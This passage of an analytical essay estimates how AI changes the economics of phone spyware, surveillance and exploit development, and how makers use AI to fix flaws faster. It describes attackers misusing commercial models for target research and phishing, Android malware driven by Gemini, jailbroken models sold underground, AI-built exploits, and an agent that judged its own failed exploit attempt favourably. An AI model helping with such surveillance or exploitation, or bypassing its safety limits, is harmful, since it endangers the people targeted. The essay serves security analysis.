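A rough example shows how much of the reading a model could save. The $50 an hour comes from Bankston and Soltani, and the other inputs are assumptions.

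A person who sends and receives 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words each, would accumulate 36,500 messages and about 550,000 words a year. An analyst who reads 200 words a minute would need 45.6 hours to read them, which would cost $2,281 at $50 an hour. Translation would add to the cost.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The year's messages, with names and times included, come to about a million tokens. A model priced at $2 per million tokens can process them all for about $2, and can finish in minutes by working on many batches at once. A model ten times as expensive would still cost only about $20.

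Suppose also that 100 of the messages matter, that the analyst misses five of them, and that the model misses ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. If an analyst then spends a minute checking each message the model flagged, the results are as follows.

| | Analyst alone | Model alone | Model, then analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time | 45.6 hours | None | 7.6 hours |
| Total cost | $2,281 | $2 | $380 |
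| Important messages missed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 0 | 364 | 0 after checking |

The model alone is more than 1,000 times cheaper than the analyst, but four out of five messages it flags are harmless. Checking the flagged messages makes up nearly all the cost of the combined method, which is only six times cheaper than the analyst alone. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, the combined cost would fall to $107, making it 21 times cheaper than the analyst alone. Whether AI passes Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test therefore depends much more on its false alarms than on the model's price.

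Some errors would be hard to remove however much an agency spent. A model or an analyst may mistake a joke for a threat, and either could miss a meeting that two people have agreed to call "lunch".

AI saves little for a service that pays full price for its exploits, because the labour of reading one person's messages costs $2,281, while the exploit chain in the main example cost $100,000 per target. The saving matters more if the service assigns an analyst to one target full-time, which would cost about $130,000 a year at the same hourly rate. Where the exploit is free, or the police take the phone, labour is nearly the whole cost.

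### What attackers already use AI for

Public evidence comes mostly from AI companies that caught attackers using their products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes several groups that used Google's model Gemini to research people. APT42, an Iranian government group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond, and also used it to translate and explain unfamiliar phrases. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to look up job roles and salaries at defence companies.

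It is often hard to link this research to an attack. A Chinese group compiled detailed information on individuals in Pakistan. Google saw no direct attack on them, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The link is clearer for a group of unknown origin that searched for particular email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all those accounts. Its campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

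In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker who tried to identify the exact make and model of a prominent person's computer, and asked an AI to find photographs of the person using it. The same information about a phone would help an attacker choose an exploit.

OpenAI has found similar uses of ChatGPT. In one case study, users had the model draft persuasive emails to academic and industry contacts in several languages, in a style OpenAI describes as tuned to local norms. Well-written messages lack the clumsy phrasing that used to give many fakes away. Herley's argument that tailored phishing emails take too much labour to be worthwhile would also be much weaker if a model could write each one for a few cents.

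OpenAI also found people linked to Chinese government entities trying to use ChatGPT for large-scale monitoring, such as analysing data gathered from social media (IT Brew, 2025). GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an operation that claimed to send Chinese security services live reports about protests in the West. It used OpenAI's tools to debug its code and write descriptions suitable for a sales pitch. This suggests a contractor looking for customers, which may have exaggerated its claims about its product. In June 2026, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reported that another group of accounts, probably from China, asked for help designing social media monitoring systems.

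AI can also operate a phone after the attacker gets in. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. The attacker can supply different goals, so Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks its developers meant it for many kinds of task. Spyware like this could spare an operator from controlling each phone by hand. But every request to an outside AI service creates a record and gives the provider a chance to cut the attacker off, as Google did when it disabled the accounts and servers involved.

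### Is AI already reading stolen data?

Until recently, spies who wanted to avoid reading everything relied on keywords. University of Texas at Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* describes Chinese hackers who spied on an American medical university for 14 months. They took over an email rule meant for jobs such as blocking profanity and used it to forward messages containing words that interested them. A keyword rule takes little work, but it misses messages that describe the subject in other words.

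AI has started to take over some of this sorting. In November, Google found that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, among other tasks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). This is the most direct evidence that states use AI for this part of the work, but it doesn't show how many fewer analysts the hackers needed or how often the AI was wrong.

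The evidence on the North Korean group Kimsuky is more detailed but mostly concerns preparation. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians found that the group had set up three systems for running language models on its own computers. The systems could answer questions by searching a private collection of documents. Kimsuky had also gathered speech-to-text tools, which could turn stolen calls into searchable text. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Genians Security Center* says there was no evidence that the group had used the transcription tools in an operation.

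The security company Paubox goes further in *North Korean group builds local AI tooling for phishing*, predicting that document search would let an attacker find the valuable material in terabytes of stolen files in "hours rather than weeks". Nobody has reported seeing Kimsuky do this.

Google wrote in February that it had not yet seen state hackers gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. Around the same time, CyberScoop noted that no state group had used Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, in contrast to a Chinese government-backed campaign that Anthropic had identified. By September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that all attackers were using AI "in some capacity". That phrase could cover anything from correcting an email to reading a stolen archive.

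AI companies can't see what attackers do with models on computers the companies don't control. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes suspected Chinese spies who broke into cloud systems and used the victims' computing power to run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. A wealthy intelligence service can run a model on its own computers. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent attackers who used commercial chatbots carelessly, and they contain very little about the best-funded services.

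### Why large services may gain more

In the example, AI would save a service with five targets about 190 hours a year, or several weeks of one analyst's time. The service might gain more from translation if none of its staff speak a target's language. A large service, by contrast, can get far more material from telecom networks, seized phones and company records than its staff could read.

Suppose an intelligence service holds a year of messages from 100,000 people. Reading them all would take about 1,750 full-time analysts and cost $228 million. A model could read them for $200,000 and rank the people by how interesting they seemed. If only 100 of them mattered, and the model found 90 of those but also wrongly picked 1% of everyone else, the analysts would get 1,089 names. Nineteen analysts could then read everything those people wrote, for about $2.5 million.

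More than nine in ten people on that list would be of no real interest to the service, and before AI no analyst would have opened their messages. A careful service might discard them after a closer look, but Schneier's essay points out that an authoritarian government may not mind flagging innocent people, since those who know that innocence won't protect them have more to fear. The service could also search the archive again whenever its interests changed, so a message nobody cared about this year might matter after the next election.

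This is a calculation about what large services could do, and they rarely reveal how much of their data goes unread. They also have to get the data first, and AI that reads messages doesn't help them get into a phone they can't open.

### What thieves could find

Criminals also have more stolen data than they can read. Coruna's criminal users searched phone owners' notes for set phrases, which works only if the owner used those words. A language model could recognise a password hidden in a list of birthdays, or work out from ordinary messages who has savings and which relative would send money in an emergency.

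At $2 per phone, reading the messages from all 42,000 devices in the Coruna campaign would cost $84,000. A thief could reduce that cost by running a keyword search first or by using stolen computing power. ITPro reports that in April investigators found an attacker running AI on powerful chips at a victim's expense.

So far, the clearest examples of criminals or unidentified attackers automating this work involve online accounts. According to CyberInsider, Google found a server whose AI-run system could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including cloud service logins. In another case, a criminal used AI agents to plan, build and run an operation that stole thousands of logins in under six hours. Neither case involved searching phones, but the same kind of system could sort passwords taken from them.

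A model's mistakes also do less harm to a thief than to a spy. If the model wrongly identifies a string of words as the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the thief tries it, finds that it doesn't work and moves on to the next phone. No analyst has to check the result, so the thief can keep costs much closer to the $2 cost of using the model alone than an intelligence service can.

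## Will AI help phone makers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them?

An AI model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the phone's maker, which is better placed to use it. Apple can give a model the full source code of iOS, while an outsider has to reconstruct the closed parts from the compiled software. Apple can also search new software for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw it removes then never becomes a zero-day. After release, a single fix protects every phone that installs the update.

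Attackers have had an advantage because they can spend months looking for one flaw, while the maker has to look everywhere. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, browser makers had quietly accepted that they couldn't get rid of every exploit, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, now thinks defenders can do better. It argues that attackers benefited from bugs that only scarce human experts could find, and that they lose this advantage once an AI model can find the same bugs cheaply.

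### What makers found with AI in 2026

Phone makers got a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it started a programme that let selected companies use it to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Phones rely on open-source software too, and Apple's July iPhone update fixed three flaws in open-source components. In October Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme, where security professionals can apply to use its strongest models.

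Mozilla has published the clearest result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of a later Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla wrote that just one such bug in a well-defended product would have been an emergency in 2025. It has not said how many of the 271 an attacker could have turned into a working exploit, or whether any attacker already knew of them.

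Apple's security notes credit the people who reported each flaw and sometimes the tools they used, so they give some idea of AI's role in finding phone flaws. The first two rows below are counts from Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) and *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026). The third comes from MacRumors (2026), which counted only credits to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding flaws.

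| iPhone update | Date | Flaws fixed | Flaws crediting an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26.5.2 | 29 June | 37 | 6 |
| iOS 26.6 | 27 July | 87 | 5 |
| iOS 26.6.1 | 17 August | 29 | At least 9 |

Besides Codex Security, the tools include Claude and the Chinese model GLM. AI's real share is probably larger, since researchers don't have to say they used it. The credits also contain little information about what Apple's own engineers have found with Mythos Preview.

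The number of fixes has risen sharply. In May, Apple fixed 84 flaws across all its systems, which SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything* called about average. On 26 October it fixed at least 329, according to Mendes's *Apple addressed 329 unique security vulnerabilities across today’s updates* (2026). The three updates in the table fixed about 150 flaws in seven weeks. A major version of iOS, such as iOS 18, used to get fixes for about 180 flaws a year, according to Parker's *AI-Accelerated Exploit Development Is Collapsing the iOS Security Model*. AI is the most likely reason for the increase, though few of the credits prove it.

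There is less evidence about Android. Google has had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but access alone doesn't show how many Android flaws the company has found or fixed as a result.

After a flaw is found, the phone maker's engineers still have to confirm the report, change the code without breaking something else and test the result on every supported phone. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. By August Apple had issued three security releases in three weeks, which MacRumors attributed to AI finding bugs faster than Apple could fix them on its usual schedule.

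### A pool of ten flaws

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In their model, a product contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is a zero-day only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D)/N. This gives:

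Attacker's expected zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the maker missed a given flaw | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the phone maker and the attacker both search little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker keeps almost everything it finds. Once the maker has found most of the flaws, it has also found most of those the attacker discovers. The attacker keeps the most when each side finds half of all the flaws.

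The two sides won't usually make the same effort. If the maker finds eight flaws and the attacker three, the attacker can expect to have 0.6 zero-days, but if the maker finds none, the attacker keeps all three. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders investing in defence. When a phone no longer gets updates, the maker's discoveries don't protect its owner, so the effect is the same as if the maker had found no flaws.

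Nobody knows how many flaws a phone contains, so it is unclear which row of the table describes phones today. The maker finds more flaws with each step down the table, even where the attacker gains, so a rising number of fixes doesn't show which row applies. Searching the same code again with a stronger model would give better evidence. If the stronger model found very little, there might be almost no flaws left. At Mozilla, the stronger model found 271 flaws after the earlier model had led to 22 fixes, so the first search had missed many.

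### What the model leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds flaws during the search, but phone makers keep adding features. If new code increased the number of flaws from 10 to 15 while each side still found eight, the attacker's expected zero-days would rise from 1.6 to 3.7. Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite", but warned in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. In that case, new bugs might appear faster than AI could find the old ones.

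The model also assumes that both sides can find every flaw. Suppose two of the ten flaws look harmless to anyone who doesn't know a secret technique. An intelligence service that has the technique keeps those two zero-days even after the maker has found the other eight. A maker has a similar advantage with flaws that are much easier to spot in source code than in the finished program.

Phones differ from the model in another way that favours the maker. Most attackers need a flaw at each stage of an exploit chain, so one leftover zero-day may be useless by itself. If better searching halved the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw at each of three independent stages, the chance of having a complete chain would fall to an eighth of what it was.

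### When many people find the same flaw

A service that keeps a zero-day secret is relying on nobody else finding the flaw and reporting it. The low rate of rediscovery in RAND's 2017 study suggests that this used to be a safe assumption. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla that makers gain little from searching for flaws, because the ones they find are unlikely to be the ones attackers hold.

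AI could change this, because people who search the same code with the same models will tend to find the same flaws. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker expects 2.5 zero-days if each side finds five flaws at random, but has none if both find the same five. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might make discoveries overlap more, which would favour the defender.

Many people can find the same flaw independently. In its July update, Apple credited 19 people or teams with finding one kernel flaw and 18 with finding another. Some of them were colleagues, but each flaw still had about 16 separate finders. About a quarter of the 87 flaws in the update were credited to more than one person or team.

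These credits don't show that AI caused the overlap, since most of the finders didn't say how they found the flaws. Apple also describes both kernel flaws only as ways for an app to crash the phone. Such flaws may be easy to find and of little use to a spy, so the flaws that intelligence services hoard could still be much harder to rediscover.

Even so, a modest rise in rediscovery would be expensive for an attacker. In the earlier model of per-target cost, λ is the yearly rate at which an attacker loses a chain for reasons other than its own attacks. If more rediscovery raised λ from 1 to 2, the cost per target would rise from $100,000 to $150,000 for a service with a $5 million chain and 100 targets a year.

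Rediscovery helps phone owners only if the person who finds the flaw again reports it to the phone's maker. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki worry that a surge in reports could push Apple to cut its rewards, and they note that it recently lowered one bounty for bypassing a Mac's privacy controls from $50,000 to $5,000. They argue that if everyone runs the same models, earning a bounty becomes more like winning a lottery. Researchers who expect someone else to report a flaw first have less reason to look for it. The July credits suggest that plenty of people were still reporting flaws.

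### A fix also shows attackers where to look

Attackers can also find flaws by studying the maker's updates. A specialist can compare the software before and after an update to see what changed and work out what was wrong. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect attackers to concentrate on fixes for flaws that Apple says someone has already exploited, since those flaws are known to be usable.

Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to be slow. Many of the flaws used by the Coruna and DarkSword kits had no public exploit until the kits leaked, even years after Apple fixed them. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from computers. The WannaCry ransomware appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

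Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens this interval. They gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the confidential reports behind them. It finished its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla releases the version that contains it. The median wait for these flaws was 19 days. An attacker with the model could have finished the first exploit 18 days before users could install the fix.

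They then tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. This is closer to the situation on an iPhone because most of the source code is secret. The model had only the finished programs from before and after each fix, some standard analysis of them and Microsoft's short public notes. It triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. For eight flaws, it built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Companies typically need seven days to get a Windows fix to 90% of their computers, even with a fairly fast system for managing updates.

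Neither test involved a phone. The Firefox exploits didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows ones assumed the attacker could already run programs on the machine. A phone attacker would have to combine both kinds of exploit, get past the phone's mitigations and find a way to reach victims. The tests are strong evidence that AI can do one slow part of the work in hours, but they don't show that anyone can turn an iPhone update into a complete exploit chain that quickly.

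Statistics on real attacks are harder to interpret. Parker, who works for iVerify, reports that according to Google the time from disclosure to exploitation had shrunk to days, and that some analysts put the average at minus one day. A negative average means many attacks began before a fix existed, so the figure mixes zero-days with n-days and can't show how long attackers need once they have a fix to study.

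Apple tests new software in betas, early versions that developers and volunteers can install. Attackers can study a fix in a beta weeks before most owners can get it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026), Apple told Reuters that it released its June fixes early to shorten this gap, because AI speeds up the development of hacking tools. Mozilla has made a similar change and now issues small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month.

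### Phones that get every update

AI will probably do more good than harm for people who have a current phone and install updates within a day or two. Each flaw that Apple or Google fixes is one fewer for attackers to find, and zero-days that attackers already have will stop working sooner if the companies find the same flaws. Attackers who learn of a flaw by studying its fix have only a short time to build an exploit chain and deliver it before these people update. So far, the criminal campaigns against iPhones have mostly relied on flaws that Apple fixed months or years earlier. If criminals start turning fixes into exploits within hours, waiting a week to restart the phone and install an update will become much riskier.

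These owners remain exposed to zero-days. On 28 September Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, part of the system that handles images, which it believed attackers had already used against a small number of people, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). Apple had been in Project Glasswing for more than five months by then, but someone else still found the flaw first. One case can't show whether such attacks are becoming rarer. Under the pool-of-flaws model, they could even become more common for a while if attackers get better at searching before makers have found most of the flaws.

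### Phones that update late or never

AI will probably leave owners of neglected or unsupported phones worse off. When a maker uses AI to fix hundreds of flaws in its newest software, each fix also gives attackers a clue to a flaw that may still exist on older phones. Attackers don't have to hurry, because an exploit for a phone that never updates can keep working for as long as people use it.

Parker writes that when iVerify studied DarkSword, up to 25% of iPhone users had versions of iOS that were vulnerable to it, because they hadn't updated or couldn't. The true share may be lower, since 25% is the top of a range and iVerify sells protection. But even a tenth of the more than one billion iPhones in use would be over 100 million phones. If an n-day chain for them cost $1 million to build, that would be about one cent per vulnerable phone.

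There is no equally clear figure for Android. The attackers in Sekoia's report presumably expected to find enough out-of-date phones, but their choice doesn't show what share of Android phones is that far behind.

Apple sends fixes to older iPhones, but often later than to newer ones. The CoreGraphics fix reached iOS 18 about four weeks after Apple had released it for newer systems (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). During those weeks, attackers could study the fix while owners of older iPhones had no update to install. Another group of fixes came to iOS 18 in August, three weeks after the release of iOS 26.6. The Windows test suggests that an attacker with a good model needs far less than three weeks for some of the work.

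The oldest supported phones get few security fixes. According to Apfelpatient, an Apple news site, Apple's May updates fixed 84 flaws across its systems, but the updates for iOS 15 and iOS 16 contained one security fix each. Some of those 84 flaws were probably in newer code that the old phones don't have, but an owner can't tell which ones.

Apple can reach more of these phones when it chooses to. On 1 April, after the DarkSword kit had leaked, it made iOS 18.7.7 available to more devices so that those with automatic updates turned on would get protection against the kit. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) notes that the fixes for DarkSword first shipped in 2025.

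## Would AI widen or narrow the lead of the strongest attackers?

Both the strongest attackers and weaker ones can use AI. Whether the lead of the strongest grows depends partly on how one measures it. One measure is what each attacker can do at all, such as remotely hacking an up-to-date iPhone. Another is the ratio of their costs per target. A third is the number of months a weaker attacker needs to match what the stronger one can do today.

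AI can move these measures in different directions. Suppose that in January only one service can break into the newest iPhone, and that by December a smaller one can too, but pays ten times as much per target. The gap in ability on this task has closed, but the smaller service got there 11 months later and still has a large cost disadvantage.

The gap in ability between attackers can also grow while the lead in months stays constant. The AI Security Institute's older estimate was that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every eight months, and its newer estimate is every 4.7 months. If one attacker's models are always six months behind another's, the leader can complete tasks 1.7 times as long at the older pace and 2.4 times as long at the newer one.

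AI could widen the gap between large and small intelligence services even if it increased their productivity by the same factor. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC is "almost certain" AI will act as a force multiplier. If AI made every service ten times as productive, one that could attack 100 people a year could attack 1,000, and one that could attack five could attack 50. The larger service would still reach 20 times as many people, but the difference would grow from 95 people to 950.

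### Why the lead might narrow

The leading attackers' scarcest advantage was their specialists, and others can now rent some of that expertise. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell AI hacking services, custom models, and models jailbroken to bypass their safety limits. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting, because criminals exaggerate what they sell, as the seller of the $17,000 iPhone exploit chain probably did.

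Many attackers already use ordinary commercial models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 types of activity in a standard catalogue of attack methods, from researching a victim to doing the final damage. Anthropic chose accounts it had detailed evidence about, so the study shows how widely attackers apply AI but not how much better it makes them.

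AI also lets small teams do more. Apple spent five years building its memory protection, and three people at Calif, working with Mythos Preview, got past it on a Mac in under a week. Calif wrote afterward that small teams "can suddenly do things that used to require entire organizations." But Calif's people are the kind of specialists who were already scarce. A small state with three such people might now manage without twenty more, while a state with none gains much less.

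Open-weight models are the strongest reason to expect the lead to narrow. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, the model was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were released one and a half to two months earlier. But it was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that matter most for breaking into phones.

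Release dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. Mythos Preview was available to selected organisations from April. In June the AI Security Institute warned that open models could soon have similar hacking abilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Axios wrote in July that open models were getting close. Neither article includes a measured lag for building exploits, so "months behind" is a reasonable estimate for hacking in general but a guess for hacking phones.

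### Cheap open models in real attacks

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available automated hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers give people access to commercial models that they couldn't or wouldn't buy openly.

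Security testers had built these frameworks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Artex, the one attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. If both run the same free software, the software itself gives neither a lead over the other.

The NCSC found changes in the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, but did not find that weak attackers had become strong. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agency wrote that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to." In terms of the three measures, this is evidence that costs are falling for ordinary attackers, but very little evidence about the upper limit of what they can do.

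The finding also concerns organisations' computer systems, not phones. The frameworks are noisy, so a company's security staff can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. An attacker who wants to keep an expensive phone exploit secret couldn't use them, but a criminal with a leaked kit might not mind being detected, especially as phone owners rarely have anyone watching for signs of an attack.

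### Kimi K3 and the Mac flaw

The nearest public test of an open-weight model against Apple's defences took place in the summer of 2026. The security researcher Matt Suiche gave Kimi K3 a Mac flaw that Calif had already exploited and asked it to take full control of the machine (*Calif MIE, Part I*, 2026). An AI agent running on the model worked for 43 active hours over five days and gained partial control of the kernel's memory, but never full control of the Mac.

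| | Calif | Suiche's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Three experts with Mythos Preview | An AI agent running on Kimi K3, with Suiche as reviewer |
| Starting point | New flaws, which the team found with the model's help | A flaw that Calif had already described |
| Machine | A physical Mac with an M5 chip | Mostly a virtual Mac |
| Time | Six days | 43 active hours over five days |
| Result | Full control | Partial control |

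The test changed too many things at once to show that the best open model was still behind Mythos Preview three months later. Calif's experts contributed most where the defence was new, and Kimi K3 had to get past that point with only general comments from Suiche, such as advice to think harder. Nobody has reported how far Mythos Preview would have got under the same conditions, or what Calif's team could have done with Kimi K3.

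Some of the differences favoured Kimi K3, which didn't have to find the flaw and could read Calif's public description of it. The virtual Mac probably made things harder. The agent attributed its failure mainly to luck and to conditions inside the virtual machine, and judged that it had already demonstrated all the insight the remaining steps needed. The agent also wrote the post, so this is its opinion of its own work. It is unclear from the post whether the virtual Mac had the same memory tagging as a physical one.

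Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. It would have helped show whether the agent could have succeeded with one more lucky run or was taking the wrong approach.

Even a partial result matters for the strongest attackers' lead, because a year earlier few people outside specialist teams could have got that far into a current Mac's kernel. The agent used an estimated 8.8 million tokens, which would cost less than $200 even at $20 per million. According to the post, models from Anthropic and OpenAI would have refused the work.

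### Why the lead might widen

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but running it takes a lot of computing hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Even the compressed version described in vessl's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* needs two servers, each with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, all 16 would cost about $2,100 for 43 hours. A criminal group could afford one such run, but a thousand would cost up to $2.1 million, depending on how many runs each pair of servers could handle at a time.

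More runs can make a large difference when each has little chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs a usable flaw for each of three stages of an exploit chain, and each run has a 1% chance of finding one for a given stage. Ten runs per stage give the attacker less than a 0.1% chance of finding all three, while a thousand runs per stage make success almost certain.

But the advantage shrinks as models improve. If one run has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, ten runs per stage give a 71% chance of finding all three, and a thousand runs per stage can only raise that to nearly 100%. Computing power therefore helps most on problems at the edge of what a model can do, which for now include the newest phones. The calculation overstates how much the large service gains from extra runs because it treats them as independent, whereas repeated runs of the same model will often miss the same flaws.

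Secret techniques may also become more valuable. Models are trained mostly on public material, so they help everyone with widely known kinds of attack, and private knowledge becomes the main difference between attackers. A leading service can give its own techniques and old exploits to an open-weight model on its own computers without showing anything to an AI company, so open models help the strongest attackers as well. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect AI to speed up the work of organisations that can already build iPhone exploits. The leaks of Coruna and DarkSword gave everyone else some of these organisations' techniques, but presumably not the newest.

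The last advantage comes after the break-in, because a service with a huge archive of messages gains far more from using AI to sort it than a rival with data from five phones.

### Did the NSA use Mythos Preview?

Leading actors may also get the strongest models first. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One source said the agency was among the organisations with access whose names Anthropic had not disclosed. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

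Axios didn't know how the NSA was using the model. Other organisations were mostly using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the NSA has systems to defend too. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported in June, citing sources, that the agency was using the model "for offensive cyber operations", with about six Anthropic staff working there. The reported aim was to gain an early advantage over adversaries who would surely use similar models.

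Other accounts of the same report are more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the model's use in offensive missions. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says that engineers showed officials how to use the model and built custom applications, but that it was unclear whether the agency used it in live operations.

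The NSA probably had the model within weeks of its announcement, as two news organisations reported, each citing its own anonymous sources. The evidence that the agency prepared to use it for attacks is weaker, and there is no public evidence that it used the model to break into a phone.

The NSA could also lose early access more easily than an advantage it builds itself. The Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. An intelligence service that depends on a company's model may lose it in a political dispute or find that the company forbids a use it wants, somewhat like a government that depends on a spyware vendor.

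Access was uneven even among friendly agencies. British intelligence could use the model through the AI Security Institute. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that CISA, which is responsible for US civilian cyber defence and tells other departments to patch their phones, did not yet have it, although the NSA, which attacks foreign systems, did.

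American companies' restrictions might also widen the gap between leading actors. China is unlikely to get approved access to a restricted model, but it has strong models of its own. *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said in November that China was "best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and other strategic targets. The agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their operations by 2028. A few months' access to one restricted model therefore gives a lead over some rivals, but perhaps not all.

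### Two rival services in the cost model

The earlier model of per-target cost can show how cheaper exploits and faster fixing might affect two services, one with 100 targets a year and one with five. As before, F is the cost of a chain, λ is the yearly rate at which it is lost for reasons other than use, and p is 1%. The figures exclude labour, and the changes in F and λ are assumed.

| Case | F | λ | Chain cost per target, 100 a year | Chain cost per target, 5 a year | Ratio |
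|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5 million | 1 | $100,000 | $1,050,000 | 10.5 |
| Cheaper chains | $500,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $105,000 | 10.5 |
| Cheaper chains and faster fixing | $500,000 | 4 | $25,000 | $405,000 | 16.2 |
| Faster fixing only | $5 million | 4 | $250,000 | $4,050,000 | 16.2 |

If the price of a chain, F, falls tenfold, both services' attacks become ten times cheaper and the ratio between their costs stays the same, because both pay the same price for a chain. That ratio changes only if chains expire sooner, which widens the large service's lead. When the expiry rate, λ, rises from 1 to 4, the number of people the large service reaches per chain falls from 50 to 20, while the small service's number falls from about five to barely more than one.

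The small service can gain ability while falling further behind. At the starting point, keeping a working chain all year cost it $5.25 million. With cheaper chains and faster fixing, it pays about $2 million, so a government with $3 million to spend can now afford an operation that was previously out of reach. But it pays 16 times as much per target as its larger rival, up from 10.5 times.

Some evidence suggests that λ is rising. The Record's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* quotes Horne as saying that major companies have fixed hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, which Android uses, have fixed more than a thousand in a month. But nobody knows how many of those flaws an attacker already knew about, so a fourfold rise in λ is a guess. If λ rose only to 2, the ratio would be 13.7.

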